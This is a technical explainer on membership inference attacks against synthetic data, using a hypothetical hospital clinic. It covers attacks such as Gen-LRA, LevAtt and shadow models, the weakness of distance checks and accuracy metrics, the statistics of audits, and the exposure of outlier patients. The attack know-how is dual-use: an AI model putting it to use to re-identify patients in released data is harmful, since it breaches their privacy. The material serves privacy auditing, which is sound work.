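The density estimate places a small bump on every reference record and averages the bumps. Let p(s) be the reference density at a synthetic record s, K(s) the height there of the target's own bump, and m the number of reference records. Adding the target changes the density at s to (m × p(s) + K(s)) / (m + 1), so each of the ten records adds approximately

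(K(s) / p(s) − 1) / (m + 1)

With 1,000 reference records, a synthetic record adds about 0.05 to the score if the target's bump is 50 times as high as the reference density there, and subtracts 0.001 if the record is too far away for the bump to reach. The score is therefore highest when several synthetic records lie close to the target in a region with few real people.

Using ten neighbours helps when the generator produces noisy copies of training records. Ward and colleagues simulated this with 40-column datasets in which half the synthetic records were training records plus random noise. When the noise was small, nearest-neighbour distance and DOMIAS did about as well as Gen-LRA, with AUCs of around 0.69. With more noise, the first two did much worse, while Gen-LRA still beat chance. Once the noise was about 1.5 times the natural spread of the data, every attack performed at chance.

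On realistic data the differences were smaller. Ward and colleagues ran nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets made by nine generators. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC in 38.6% of runs, and the next best attack in 16.0%. These were the averages over the 100 runs with the most detected leakage:

| Attack | AUC | Members found at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-LRA | 0.589 | 21.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.579 | 17.5% |
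| Counting within a radius | 0.548 | 13.4% |
| DOMIAS | 0.546 | 14.0% |
| LOGAN | 0.493 | 10.5% |

Of these 100 runs, 42 came from RealTabFormer, a generator built on a language model that often copies training records almost exactly, which helps the distance attack. In about 60% of all runs, Gen-LRA was not the best attack, so a data holder who runs only one of these attacks will often miss the strongest signal. Ward and colleagues point out that a data holder, who knows the true members, can also try different numbers of neighbours and report the best result. Some of the reported improvement will be luck unless the data holder checks the chosen setting on people whose records were not used to choose it.

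### Distance to closest record as a pass mark

Many data holders run no attack and instead use the distance-to-closest-record (DCR) check, which compares the synthetic data with the training data as a whole. In the usual version, the data holder measures the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest training record and takes the 5th percentile, the distance below which the closest 5% fall. The data holder then does the same for held-out real records. The synthetic dataset passes if its 5th percentile is at least as large as that of the held-out records.

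Scassola and colleagues use a version that measures the share of training records that lie closer to the synthetic data than to the held-out data, and they count a share well above 50% as a leak. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) divides the average distance from synthetic to real records by the average distance between neighbouring real records, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of closeness. This ratio uses only numerical columns, so in a hospital table it would leave out patients' diagnoses.

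In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested the check against shadow-model attacks. They used three generators on three non-medical datasets, with 100 unusual target records for each combination. Every synthetic dataset passed in seven of the nine combinations, yet in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of targets, and for some it exceeded 0.8. To rule out the possibility that choosing unusual targets explained the result, they attacked all 1,000 training records in one combination. Every dataset had passed there too, but the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54.

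The check did not separate safer datasets from riskier ones. In one combination, 12% of the synthetic datasets failed a stricter test that combined DCR with two similar measures, but the attack worked equally well when Yao and colleagues left those datasets out. They also tested ten synthetic datasets from each of two diffusion models. All 20 passed, but in most of them, an attacker with only the synthetic data and shadow models found more than 5% of members with no false alarms. Average distance did not predict attack success either. The correlations between the two ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, and they would be clearly negative if greater distance meant better privacy.

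Checking the distance to the closest synthetic record can miss an obvious leak. The Adult census table contains one person whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". When Yao and colleagues trained CTGAN with that person included, 92% of the synthetic datasets contained the value, and without the person none did. Anyone who sees the value in the release can infer that the person was in the training data. The distance check misses this because country is only one of 15 columns, and the synthetic records with that value differ so much from the real person in the other columns that they are not the closest ones.

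The gap between the check and the attacks is partly due to the attackers' knowledge, since Yao and colleagues gave them copies of the generator's training procedure. But distance performed respectably in the benchmark by Ward and colleagues, who used it as an attack score on known members and non-members. The DCR check reduces the same distances to one comparison between whole datasets, which can detect wholesale copying but not whether a particular person stands out. Pilgram and colleagues advise against reporting privacy with similarity measures alone.

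### Digits that a language model remembers

Distance attacks can also miss copied numbers. Suppose a patient's hospital bill was 21,347.85 dollars and a synthetic record shows 91,347.85. The amounts are 70,000 dollars apart, so a distance attack would treat the records as very different. But six of the seven digits match, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Generators built on language models can leak in this way because they write numbers a few characters at a time. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the attack LevAtt, described in *When Tables Leak*, to detect this leakage. The attacker writes each record as a string and counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the target's string into a synthetic record's. This count, called the Levenshtein or edit distance, is 1 for the two bills. The score is based on the distance to the closest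 synthetic record, and the attacker needs neither reference data nor knowledge of the generator.

One way to generate synthetic rows is to give a model 32 to 128 real rows in its prompt and have it write more like them. On one dataset of baseball statistics, the LevAtt attack identified all 128 rows given to TabPFN-v2, a model trained on tables, without a mistake, while attacks based on ordinary distance and density missed the leak. Across 35 datasets, TabPFN-v2 and LLaMA 3.3 70B leaked significantly, and GPT-4o-mini leaked relatively little.

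In the other, the data holder trains a smaller language model on the whole table. The attack was weaker here, with an AUC of 0.65 against RealTabFormer and 0.54 to 0.56 against versions built on two LLaMA models. RealTabFormer leaked more than the LLaMA versions even though its training includes a safeguard that keeps synthetic records a minimum distance from real ones. Such a safeguard does not always stop a generator from repeating its training data digit by digit.

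Randomly altering some digits as the model writes them defeated LevAtt with little loss of quality, but this does not protect against attacks that rely on other signals. LevAtt depends on long numbers, which should be plentiful in bills and laboratory results but rare in a table of yes/no diagnosis codes.

These attacks treat a patient as one row, but hospital databases often spread a patient's records across linked tables of admissions, test results and prescriptions. Ward (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, found that single-table attacks systematically underestimate how much a release of linked tables reveals about a person. An attack that compared each person's linked records as a whole detected leaks that the single-table attacks missed.

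## What does an attack accuracy near 50 percent show?

An attack accuracy near 50% on a balanced test shows that one attack, using the knowledge its attacker had, could not separate members from non-members on average. A stronger attack or a better-informed attacker might succeed against the same release. An attack that fails on average may still identify a few people with near certainty.

The choice of attack alone can move the result from near chance to strong inference. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, audited a language model's rewrites of real documents, including readers' comments on New York Times articles. An older audit method, which plants artificial records in the training data and looks for traces of them in the output, had an AUC of 0.51 on the comments. Their own attack compared the meaning of each of the most distinctive real comments with that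 of the nearest rewritten comment. It had an AUC of 0.93, because the model had changed the wording but kept much of the content.

Extra knowledge also helps an attacker. In *Lost in the Averages*, the mean AUC rose from 0.601 to 0.792 when the attacker knew the whole training dataset except whether the target was in it. Repeating an attack can help too. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that several runs of the same attack, differing only in their random settings, together found about five times as many members as a single run. Each run had a false positive rate of 1%, and combining them produced more false alarms.

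Some auditors still treat chance-level accuracy as a pass. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), by Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues at the synthetic data company Gretel, describes a distance attack whose accuracy and precision should both fall below 50% for a release to earn the grade "Excellent". The overall grade is an average over many simulated attacks with different thresholds, so weak settings reduce a strong one's effect on the result. The scheme also rewards accuracy far below 50%, which is a sign of a leak because an attacker could reverse every guess and be right more often than not.

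*An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* interprets near-random attack results more cautiously, as evidence of limited exposure to the kind of attacker it simulated. Its distance measures still showed that the risk was uneven across records.

### A hundred exposed patients

Suppose an attack on the clinic's release identifies 100 of the 10,000 members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. On the balanced test, it correctly labels those 100 and, on average, half of the other 9,900 members and half of the 10,000 non-members. That makes 10,050 correct labels out of 20,000, an accuracy of 50.25%.

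The AUC is also close to 0.5. A randomly chosen member has a 1 percent chance of being one of the 100, who all score higher than any non-member. Any other member has an even chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is therefore 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. An auditor who saw only the accuracy and the AUC would probably report that the attack had failed, although it had exposed 100 patients.

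In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) compare two imaginary attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Only the first lets an attacker learn anything definite about a person.

A higher accuracy can mislead too. Carlini and colleagues attacked an image classifier by labelling the images with the lowest error as members, and the attack was 60% accurate. But only 48% of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members were members, while the 1% it rated least likely were all non-members. The attack was good at recognising non-members but almost useless for confirming membership.

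They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack on the clinic can wrongly label only ten non-members as members. It correctly identifies all 100 exposed patients and about ten other members, so the TPR is 1.1%, 11 times what guessing would achieve. At an FPR of 10%, the TPR would be 10.9% against 10% for guessing, and the leak would be hard to see. The AUC has the same weakness because it averages the TPR over every possible FPR. For an attack at chance, three-quarters of the area under the curve comes from FPRs above 50%, where the attacker wrongly labels most non-members as members.

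This pattern also occurs in real experiments. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested LiRA, the attack designed by Carlini and colleagues. LiRA trains shadow models with and without a target record, fits a bell curve to the models' confidence about the record in each case, and compares how likely the real model's confidence is under each curve. A version that needs less computation uses only the shadow models trained without the target. Against an image classifier trained to limit overfitting, one form of this version had an AUC of 0.49, slightly worse than chance. At an FPR of 0.1%, it still identified 1.5% of members, about 15 times as many as guessing would.

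Accuracy is still used. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) had AI agents carry out a written security audit of clinical prediction models. Under the audit's instructions, membership inference is scored by the average accuracy of a shadow-model attack.

### Is a low false positive rate enough?

The TPR at a low FPR is still an average over all members. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a deliberately absurd system called "name and shame", which announces whether one person was in the training data and reveals nothing else. That person has no privacy, yet in the clinic's test the announcement could raise the TPR by at most one member in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. Adding more patients who are safe would lower that figure further. Aerni and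 colleagues therefore recommend measuring the TPR for the most vulnerable records alone.

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in diagnostic models trained on real patients' data. Attacks on a few patients succeeded almost every time while the overall results stayed close to chance, and evaluating the attacks at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 did not reveal this.

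Averaging over training sets can also hide a leak, so *Lost in the Averages* keeps the dataset fixed. For the generator Synthpop and the Adult census table, 94% of the people whose AUC was above 0.8 with the fixed dataset fell below 0.8 when the game averaged over training sets.

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, found a different fault in the usual calculation. Auditors often pool everyone's scores and apply a single threshold, but the same threshold can give each person a different FPR. A pooled FPR of 0.1% might mean 5% for one person in 50 and zero for everyone else. In their experiments, pooling overstated the average TPR. They correct this by rescaling each person's score before pooling. They subtract the average score from shadow models trained without that person, then divide by the spread of those scores. This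 requires no extra training and brought the pooled figures close to the true average.

They also found that drawing all the shadow training sets from one limited pool exaggerates leakage. The sets overlap, so the models trained on them vary less than they would if each set were new, and the "in" and "out" scores look further apart than they are. If each set contains half of the pool, as when the clinic trains on 10,000 of its 20,000 records, the simplest version of their formula turns a true AUC of 0.60 into an estimate of about 0.64. Pooling and overlap can therefore make a release look riskier than it is, but they do not mean that there is no leak.

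### How many people the test needs

A small test can also miss a leak through bad luck. An attack that guesses at random will not score exactly 50%, and its accuracy on n records varies from one test to the next with a standard error of

0.5 / √n

The standard error of the accuracy is 3.5 percentage points for 200 records and 0.35 points for 20,000. The clinic's 100 exposed patients raise the accuracy by only 0.25 points. With 20,000 records, the accuracy would have to exceed about 50.6% for the clinic to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that the attack beat chance. That would happen about one time in six. For an 80% chance of detecting the leak, the clinic would need about 247,000 records, half of them members.

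Testing the AUC would help slightly. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the standard error of the AUC at chance is about 0.004. The leak raises the AUC by 0.005, so the clinic would detect it about a third of the time.

However, the clinic would easily see the leak if it looked only at the highest scores, because the top 100 would all be members. If the scores contained no information, the chance of that would be about one in 10^30, and the chance of even 20 members in a row would be about one in a million. Amin and colleagues use a test of this kind, in which the attack doesn't have to guess on every record. The auditor counts how many of the attack's positive guesses are members and compares the count with what coin tosses would produce. The auditor should fix the number of guesses in advance, to avoid picking a cut-off that looks good by chance.

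The clinic has too few non-members to measure very low false positive rates (FPRs). An FPR of 0.001% corresponds to a tenth of a person among its 10,000 non-members. If the attack wrongly labels none of them as members, the true FPR could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) mentions an attack that had 100% precision on a hepatitis dataset but identified only one member.

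The size of the held-out group often limits the test's precision. Steier and colleagues describe a procedure that holds back 5% of the records and adds an equal number of training records. With 10,000 patients, the test covers 1,000 people and has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

When an auditor measures each patient's risk separately, the sample consists of trained models instead of people. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 diagnostic models on random halves of each dataset, so each patient's record was in about 100 of them. With that many models, if the attack does no better than chance on a patient, the patient's measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.04. If the attack did no better than chance on any of a clinic's 10,000 patients, about 500 would still score above 0.567 by luck. The auditor would need to retest those 500 on newly trained models before concluding that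 any of them is exposed.

### Showing that an attack is at chance

Auditors often report that an attack was "not significantly better than chance". To reach that result, they assume that the attack is guessing and check whether the data provide strong evidence against that assumption. A small test rarely provides such evidence, so a hospital could make this result more likely by testing the attack on fewer people.

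If an attack scores 51% on 200 records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 58%. That result is consistent with pure guessing, but also with 57.5%, the attack's accuracy in the clinic's first audit. On 20,000 records, the interval for the same score would be 50.3% to 51.7%, which excludes the 50% expected from guessing.

To show that an attack is close to chance, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which reverses the starting assumption. The auditor assumes that the leak is at least as large as some limit and must find evidence against it. This requires three things:

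- a limit, or margin, chosen before the results are known and justified by the harm it would allow
- enough records to tell a leak of that size from no leak
- a confidence interval that lies entirely inside the margin

For a membership audit, the upper end of the interval usually matters most, since the concern is that the attack does better than chance. For each margin, the table's middle column shows how many records, half of them members, are needed for an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence if the attack really is at chance. The last column shows how many of the clinic's 10,000 members an attack could identify with certainty, while guessing the rest, before its accuracy reached the margin.

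| Margin above 50% accuracy | Records needed | Members who could be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 620 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 15,500 | 400 |
| 0.25 points | 247,000 | 100 |

The clinic's 20,000 records are enough for a margin of one point, so it could truthfully report that the attack's accuracy was within one point of chance even if 400 patients were exposed. Few people would consider that leak negligible, so a narrow margin on accuracy is a weak guarantee of privacy.

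An equivalence test on the highest scores gives a much tighter limit. Suppose the clinic uses a separate group of non-members to set a threshold that only 0.1% of them exceed, and ten of the 10,000 members score above it, which is the number expected by chance. The 95% upper limit on the TPR is about 0.17%, so the result is compatible with up to about 17 members above the threshold, rather than 400 exposed patients. This limit applies only to the attack the clinic ran.

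### What a positive guess is worth

As in the clinic's first audit, an outsider's positive guesses are less reliable when the base rate, the share of members among the people considered, is low. Suppose the 10,000 patients now come from a region of a million people instead of 200,000, so that one person in 100 is a member, and an attacker tests everyone in the region. The table compares an attack that is slightly better than chance for everyone with one that identifies a few people with very few mistakes.

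| | Slight edge on everyone | Strong on a few |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 55% | 1% |
| FPR | 45% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 55% | 50.5% |
| Members labelled as members | 5,500 | 100 |
| Non-members labelled as members | 445,500 | 99 |
| Share of positive guesses that are right | 1.2% | 50% |

On a balanced test, 55% of the positive guesses from the attack with a slight edge would be right. In the region, only 1.2% are right, barely more than the 1% for names drawn at random. The attack with lower accuracy produces a list of 199 people, about half of whom are patients.

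If π is the base rate, the share of positive guesses that are right is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is the attack's precision, which Jebreel and Sánchez call its positive predictive value. A positive guess multiplies the odds that someone is a member by the ratio of TPR to FPR. That ratio is 1.2 for the attack with a slight edge and 100 for the one that is strong on a few people. If the odds start at 1 to 99, a positive guess from the second attack raises them to 100 to 99, or about even.

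Jebreel and Sánchez use this kind of calculation to argue that membership attacks are less threatening than published results suggest. Many researchers set the threshold using scores from the model they are attacking, whose members they know. An outsider has to set it using shadow models, and it may not transfer well to the target. In one of their tests on image classifiers, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average. With one member in 100 people, about 67% of positive guesses were right, though this share varied widely between models. With one in ten, it was 91%. If the FPR of the clinic's stronger attack rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, only 9% of its positive guesses would be right.

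*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* reaches a similar conclusion from published attacks on machine learning models. It finds that only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset kept high precision at realistic base rates.

The people an attack identifies at a low FPR can also change from run to run. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* found that, for most attacks, repeated runs agreed on fewer than ten members at an FPR of 0.1% and fewer than 50 at 1%. Jebreel and Sánchez also found the lists of identified people unstable, although the ranking of records by risk was steadier. A hospital should therefore be wary of removing the patients identified in a single audit run and treating the rest as safe.

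These objections are weaker when the attacker already suspects that someone is a member. The base rate is the attacker's estimate before the attack, and an employer who has seen an applicant near the clinic would start higher than one in 100. If the employer thinks the chance of membership is one in two, a positive guess from the attack with a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.01% raises it to 99%. Jebreel and Sánchez themselves note that an attack with moderate precision is still a risk, because a list of likely members can guide further investigation.

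### A control group for released data

For synthetic text, a direct way to look for leaks is to search the release for details of real people, such as phone numbers. Some matches will be coincidences. Amin and colleagues estimate how many by using held-out records as a control group. As in the partitioning method, they split the real records at random, here with an even chance of either group, and generate the synthetic data from the training group alone. The search then has two steps:

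1. List details that are rare in all the real data combined, such as a phone number or a run of 11 to 20 words that only one person's record contains.
2. Count how many of these details appear in the synthetic data, separately for the two groups.

A match with the held-out group is called a phantom disclosure, because that person's record was not in the training group. A generator might produce such a match because it learned which area codes are common, because it already encoded the format of a phone number, or because it builds on a language model trained on public data that included the same document. The auditor doesn't need to know which explanation applies, because all of them should affect both groups equally. A surplus of matches in the training group therefore points to a leak.

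If the generator learned nothing about individuals, each match should be equally likely to fall in either group. Let M be the total number of matches and d the number that belong to a given person. At the 5% level, Amin and colleagues conclude that there is a leak if the number in the training group reaches

M / 2 + √(½ × ln(20) × sum of d² over all people)

One test used a dataset of financial documents containing invented personal details. A language model trained on half of the documents reproduced 763 rare personal details, 492 from the training group and 271 from the held-out group. The training group's count was well above the threshold of about 423, so the surplus was far too large for chance. The 271 held-out matches, 36% of the total, were coincidences, because the model hadn't trained on those documents. A similar number of the training group's matches are probably coincidences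 too, which leaves roughly 220 that the model produced because it had trained on the documents containing them.

The sum of d² is needed because matches from the same person are not independent. When Amin and colleagues trained the model on the same data with differential privacy, it reproduced 13,693 rare runs of words, of which 7,269 came from the training group. If these were independent, the surplus over half would be about seven standard errors. But one copied paragraph contains many overlapping runs. The threshold that allows for this was about 7,845, so the test found no evidence of a leak.

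An attack accuracy near 50 percent does not rule out a leak. The test gives a lower limit for the training group's share of the matches, here 46%, but no upper limit. Applying the same inequality in the other direction would put the upper limit at about 60%. For personal details, the same model produced only 26 matches, 15 of them from the training group, so the range is about 30% to 85%, which includes both no leak and a severe one. The paper also converts such counts into a lower limit on epsilon.

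Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can disprove safety but cannot prove it. They still consider a failure to find a leak informative when there are few matches and the auditor has searched for the details that matter. This is reasonable for the 26 matches. The share from the training group is very uncertain, but the audit found at most 15 personal details that could have leaked. A hospital could make the same argument only for the kinds of detail it had searched for. None of the six datasets in these experiments was clinical.

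## Why can some patients be exposed when the average attack fails?

A few patients affect the generator far more than others do. Adding one more patient with high blood pressure hardly changes a synthetic dataset, but adding one with an enormous hospital bill can change hundreds of synthetic records. An attack on that patient may succeed almost every time. Because such patients are few, the attack's average accuracy over everyone is still close to chance, as it was for the clinic with 100 exposed patients.

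### How one record leaves a trace

An unusual patient's record can extend the range of a column, add a new value to it, or link two columns that would otherwise look unrelated.

A patient with an extreme value can have the widest effect by stretching the range of a variable. A simple generator may divide the range of hospital bills, from smallest to largest, into equal bins and count the patients in each. To make a synthetic bill, it picks a bin according to those counts and draws an amount at random from within it. Suppose a hospital trains such a generator, with 25 bins, on 1,000 patients. One patient has a bill of $2 million, and the others have bills of up to $300,000. Of those others, 900 have bills under $80,000, averaging $20,000.

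| | Patient left out | Patient included |
|---|---|---|
| Largest real bill | $300,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Width of each bin | $12,000 | $80,000 |
| Average of the synthetic bills under $80,000 | about $20,000 | about $40,000 |

With the patient included, all 900 smaller bills fall into the first bin, and the generator spreads them evenly between 0 and 80,000 dollars, which doubles their average. About 37% of the time, no synthetic patient will have a bill in the top bin, but the doubled average will still reveal that someone with a huge bill was in the training data.

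Stadler and colleagues found this kind of leak in the software for two differentially private generators, which read each column's range and list of categories directly from the training data. A hospital can avoid the leak by taking the ranges from elsewhere, but this can make the synthetic data less accurate. When Stadler and colleagues gave BayNet, a Bayesian network generator without formal privacy guarantees, ranges from another year's Texas hospital records, the average accommodation charge in the synthetic data was 218,000 to 232,000 dollars, compared with 9,000 to 11,000 dollars in the real data. Very wide bins would produce this kind of error. With ranges taken from the training data, the typical error fell from 215,000 dollars to 9,000.

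A patient's record is easier to detect when it adds a category that no other training record contains. In synthetic census data, for example, the entry "Holland-Netherlands" appeared only when the one person who had it was in the training set.

Correlations can give subtler evidence that a patient was included. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients have one rare condition, ten have another, and nobody has both. The correlation between the two columns is −0.01. If one patient has both, it rises to 0.09. For two conditions that each affect 300 patients, one more patient with both raises the correlation by only about 0.005, while chance moves it by about 0.03 from one sample to the next. Even the overlap between rare conditions isn't conclusive, because two unrelated conditions this rare would overlap by chance in about one sample in ten.

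The size of the training set matters too. One patient has a hundredth as much effect on an average in a set of 100,000 as in a set of 1,000. The effect of a patient with an extreme value on the range does not shrink in this way, but a larger set is more likely to contain someone else who is just as extreme.

### Ten targets in each dataset

Stadler and colleagues measured how much this exposure varies from person to person. They used 50,000 Texas hospital discharge records from 2013, with 18 columns, and the 45,222 people in the Adult table. Each training set had 1,000 records, and they ran the attack described earlier, with ten shadow models.

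The attacks on each dataset targeted five people chosen at random and five outliers chosen by hand. Each outlier had either a rare category or a number beyond the 95th percentile of its column. The Texas outliers were two patients with high total charges, one with high non-covered charges, and two with an unusually high severity of illness and risk of death. The three generators, IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN, had no formal privacy protection. IndHist fills in each column independently.

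The results are privacy gains (1 minus the attacker's advantage), and an attacker facing a gain of g guesses correctly with probability 1 − g/2. The randomly chosen people had gains close to 1. The outliers did much worse:

| Data and generator | Attacker's features | Privacy gain | Attacker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, all three generators | Summary statistics | Below 0.8 on average for four of five outliers | More than 60% of the time |
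| Texas, CTGAN | Summary statistics | Below 0.3 for three of five | More than 85% |
| Texas, CTGAN | Summary statistics | Below 0.005 for one of five | More than 99.7% |
| Adult, IndHist | Summary statistics | 0.64 for the most exposed | 68% |
| Adult, IndHist | Correlations | Below 0.32 for the most exposed | More than 84% |

For one Texas patient, publishing CTGAN's synthetic data gave almost no more protection against this attack than publishing the real records.

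The last two rows come from the same generator and the same five outliers. An auditor who tried only summary statistics would have put the lowest privacy gain at 0.64. Switching to correlations halved that figure, and a different person was most exposed. The generator also mattered. The three Texas patients whose gains were below 0.3 with CTGAN had gains of up to 0.77 with IndHist. Stadler and colleagues conclude that a data holder cannot predict the lowest privacy gain in advance, because it depends on which features an attacker will use and whether the generator preserves them.

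The near-certain results should be discounted somewhat because of the flaw that Sarmin and colleagues found, which let the attacker win by detecting that some extreme record was present. A real attacker would still have to work out whose record it was, which may be easy for a two-million-dollar bill but hard for a charge just above the 95th percentile. The five outliers were also chosen because they seemed likely to be vulnerable, so the four-out-of-five result doesn't estimate what share of hospital patients are exposed.

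### Choosing whom to attack

Auditors can rarely run a full shadow-model attack on every patient. *Achilles' Heels* reports that attacking one record took 1.5 to 6 hours on dedicated computers, so attacking everyone in a dataset of only 1,000 people could take 250 days. Auditors therefore attack a handful of people, and which people they choose affects the result.

Stadler and colleagues looked for records with a single rare or extreme value. Houssiau and colleagues chose the record with the lowest likelihood, which they calculated by multiplying the frequencies of its values. Both approaches consider one column at a time, so neither would pick out a 25-year-old with a hip replacement. That combination is rare, but many patients are 25 and many have had a hip replacement.

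*Achilles' Heels* proposes comparing whole records. The auditor measures the distance d from a record x to every other record in the real data and averages the five smallest:

V(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / 5

The attack targets the records with the highest scores. In a table with only categorical columns, d is the share of columns in which two records differ. If a table has 17 columns and a person's five closest neighbours differ from that person in 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 of them, the average is 3.6 columns and the score is 3.6 / 17, or 0.21. For numerical columns, the method rescales the values to between 0 and 1 and uses cosine distance, which compares the proportions between a record's numbers.

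The paper tested each way of choosing on ten people per dataset and generator, with 4,000 shadow models for every target. These were the average AUCs:

| How the targets were chosen | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| One rare or extreme value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest likelihood | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
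| Distance to five neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The distance score beat the best of the other methods by 7 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, and random choice by 21. For BayNet's synthetic UK census data, an auditor who attacked random people would have reported an AUC of 0.54, close to chance, even though ten other people had an average AUC of 0.86. The distance score also kept a lead of about 5 points when the researchers switched to a very different attack, a neural network that takes the synthetic records directly as input.

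The score needs only the real data, and an ordinary computer can calculate it. For 10,000 patients, the clinic would compare about 50 million pairs of records. It could then attack the ten highest scorers along with ten random patients, because typical people are not always safe. With Synthpop, attacks on random people in the UK census reached an AUC of 0.73. However, the score ignores the generator, so it gives the same list for every generator, while Stadler and colleagues found that the exposed people varied between generators. *Achilles' Heels* itself suggests that GANs may need a different measure.

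*Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, a master's thesis (Niederhametner, 2023), found a much weaker link between being unusual and being exposed. Niederhametner attacked every record in the training halves of four medical datasets, which covered caesarean births, heart disease, breast cancer and thyroid disease and ranged from 80 to about 3,400 patients. Using four generators and five ways of detecting outliers gave 80 comparisons. The attack was significantly more accurate on outliers than on other patients in only six of them, and about four would be expected by chance.

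The thesis is weak evidence against the other results because of its design. For each patient, it trained one generator with the patient's record and one without it, then sampled many synthetic datasets from each. Two generators can also differ because of random variation in training, and the classifier could not separate that variation from the patient's influence. These random differences could hide a real effect. *Achilles' Heels* used 2,000 generators of each kind per target, so the random differences largely averaged out.

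### Removing the exposed patients

If a hospital can find its most exposed patients, it could leave them out of the training data so that their records cannot affect the generator's output. But other patients may then become the unusual ones.

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, demonstrated this with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled photographs. They trained 200,000 models on random subsets, used the LiRA attack to measure how easy each image was to identify as a member, and removed the 5,000 easiest. They then trained new models on the other 45,000 and attacked again. These are the results at a false positive rate of 0.01%:

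| Images attacked | Members found per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, before removal | 150 |
| The 45,000 that would stay, before removal | 10 |
| The same 45,000, after removal and retraining | 60 |

Removing the 5,000 images easiest to attack more than halved the attack's overall success rate, but the remaining images became six times as exposed as before. The smaller training set doesn't explain these changes, since removing 5,000 random images left the attack almost as strong. Chance variation in the measurements doesn't explain them either, since two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 easiest images. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues suggest that images that had seemed ordinary beside the extreme ones became the new extremes.

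The same thing can happen with the hospital bills. Once the patient with the 2-million-dollar bill is gone, the patient with the 300,000-dollar bill sets the range. How exposed that patient is depends on the next-highest bill. If it is 290,000 dollars, removing the 300,000-dollar patient would narrow the bins only from 12,000 to 11,600 dollars, so that patient leaves little trace. The hospital could stop removing people once the most extreme remaining bills are close to others.

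*Achilles' Heels* leaves open whether the effect carries over to synthetic data. Niederhametner tested this by removing every patient whom the shadow-model attack had correctly identified with a confidence above 0.65, then running the attack again. Its accuracy on the removed patients fell by an average of 29 to 48 points, depending on the generator. Its accuracy on the remaining patients rose by an average of 5 points, and 7.8% of those previously not at risk became at risk.

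Both changes would have appeared to some extent even if removal had done nothing. The attack had classified every removed patient correctly, but some of those results were lucky guesses that a second run would not repeat. The remaining patients included all the unlucky misses, so the attack's accuracy on them was likely to rise. The experiment on photographs avoids this problem because each score is an average over so many models.

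Removing at-risk patients also has a drawback for medicine, because patients with rare conditions are often the reason researchers want the data. In Niederhametner's balanced datasets, prediction models trained on the synthetic data mostly performed about as well with the at-risk patients removed as with them included. This is weaker reassurance for rare diseases. In the thyroid data, two kinds of thyroid dysfunction made up about 5% and 2% of patients, and most of the generators failed to reproduce their patterns even before anyone was removed.

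A hospital can instead keep these patients and reduce their influence. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave unusual records less weight when training a differentially private generator. On simulated data with planted outliers, the attacker's advantage against the most unusual tenth of records fell only from 0.76 to 0.73. Results on real data were mixed.

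Another option is to alter the values that stand out, as Sidorenko and Tiwald did when they brought their best attack down to chance. They did not check whether anyone besides their two targets became more exposed. Their method also works on one column at a time, so a 25-year-old with a hip replacement would keep both values, even though the combination is unusual. It treats a category as rare if fewer than about five to eight people share it, so it would erase many rare diagnoses in a table with thousands of diagnosis codes.

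### Do such attackers exist?

A hospital might object that audits of outliers assume an unlikely attacker, who would have to know the target's record, know how the generator was trained, and happen to target one of the few exposed patients. Niederhametner adds that attackers cannot tell whether their target is one of those patients, so they cannot know whether to trust a guess. The thesis concludes that the overall privacy risk is not serious.

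A shadow-model attacker can test whether a particular patient is exposed. The attacker knows which practice releases were trained with the target's record, so they can set some aside and test the classifier on them. If the classifier is correct on 99% of these held-out releases, the target is probably exposed, but at 52% its guess is nearly worthless. This check is only as good as the attacker's reference data and knowledge of the generator, but it requires no access to the hospital's records.

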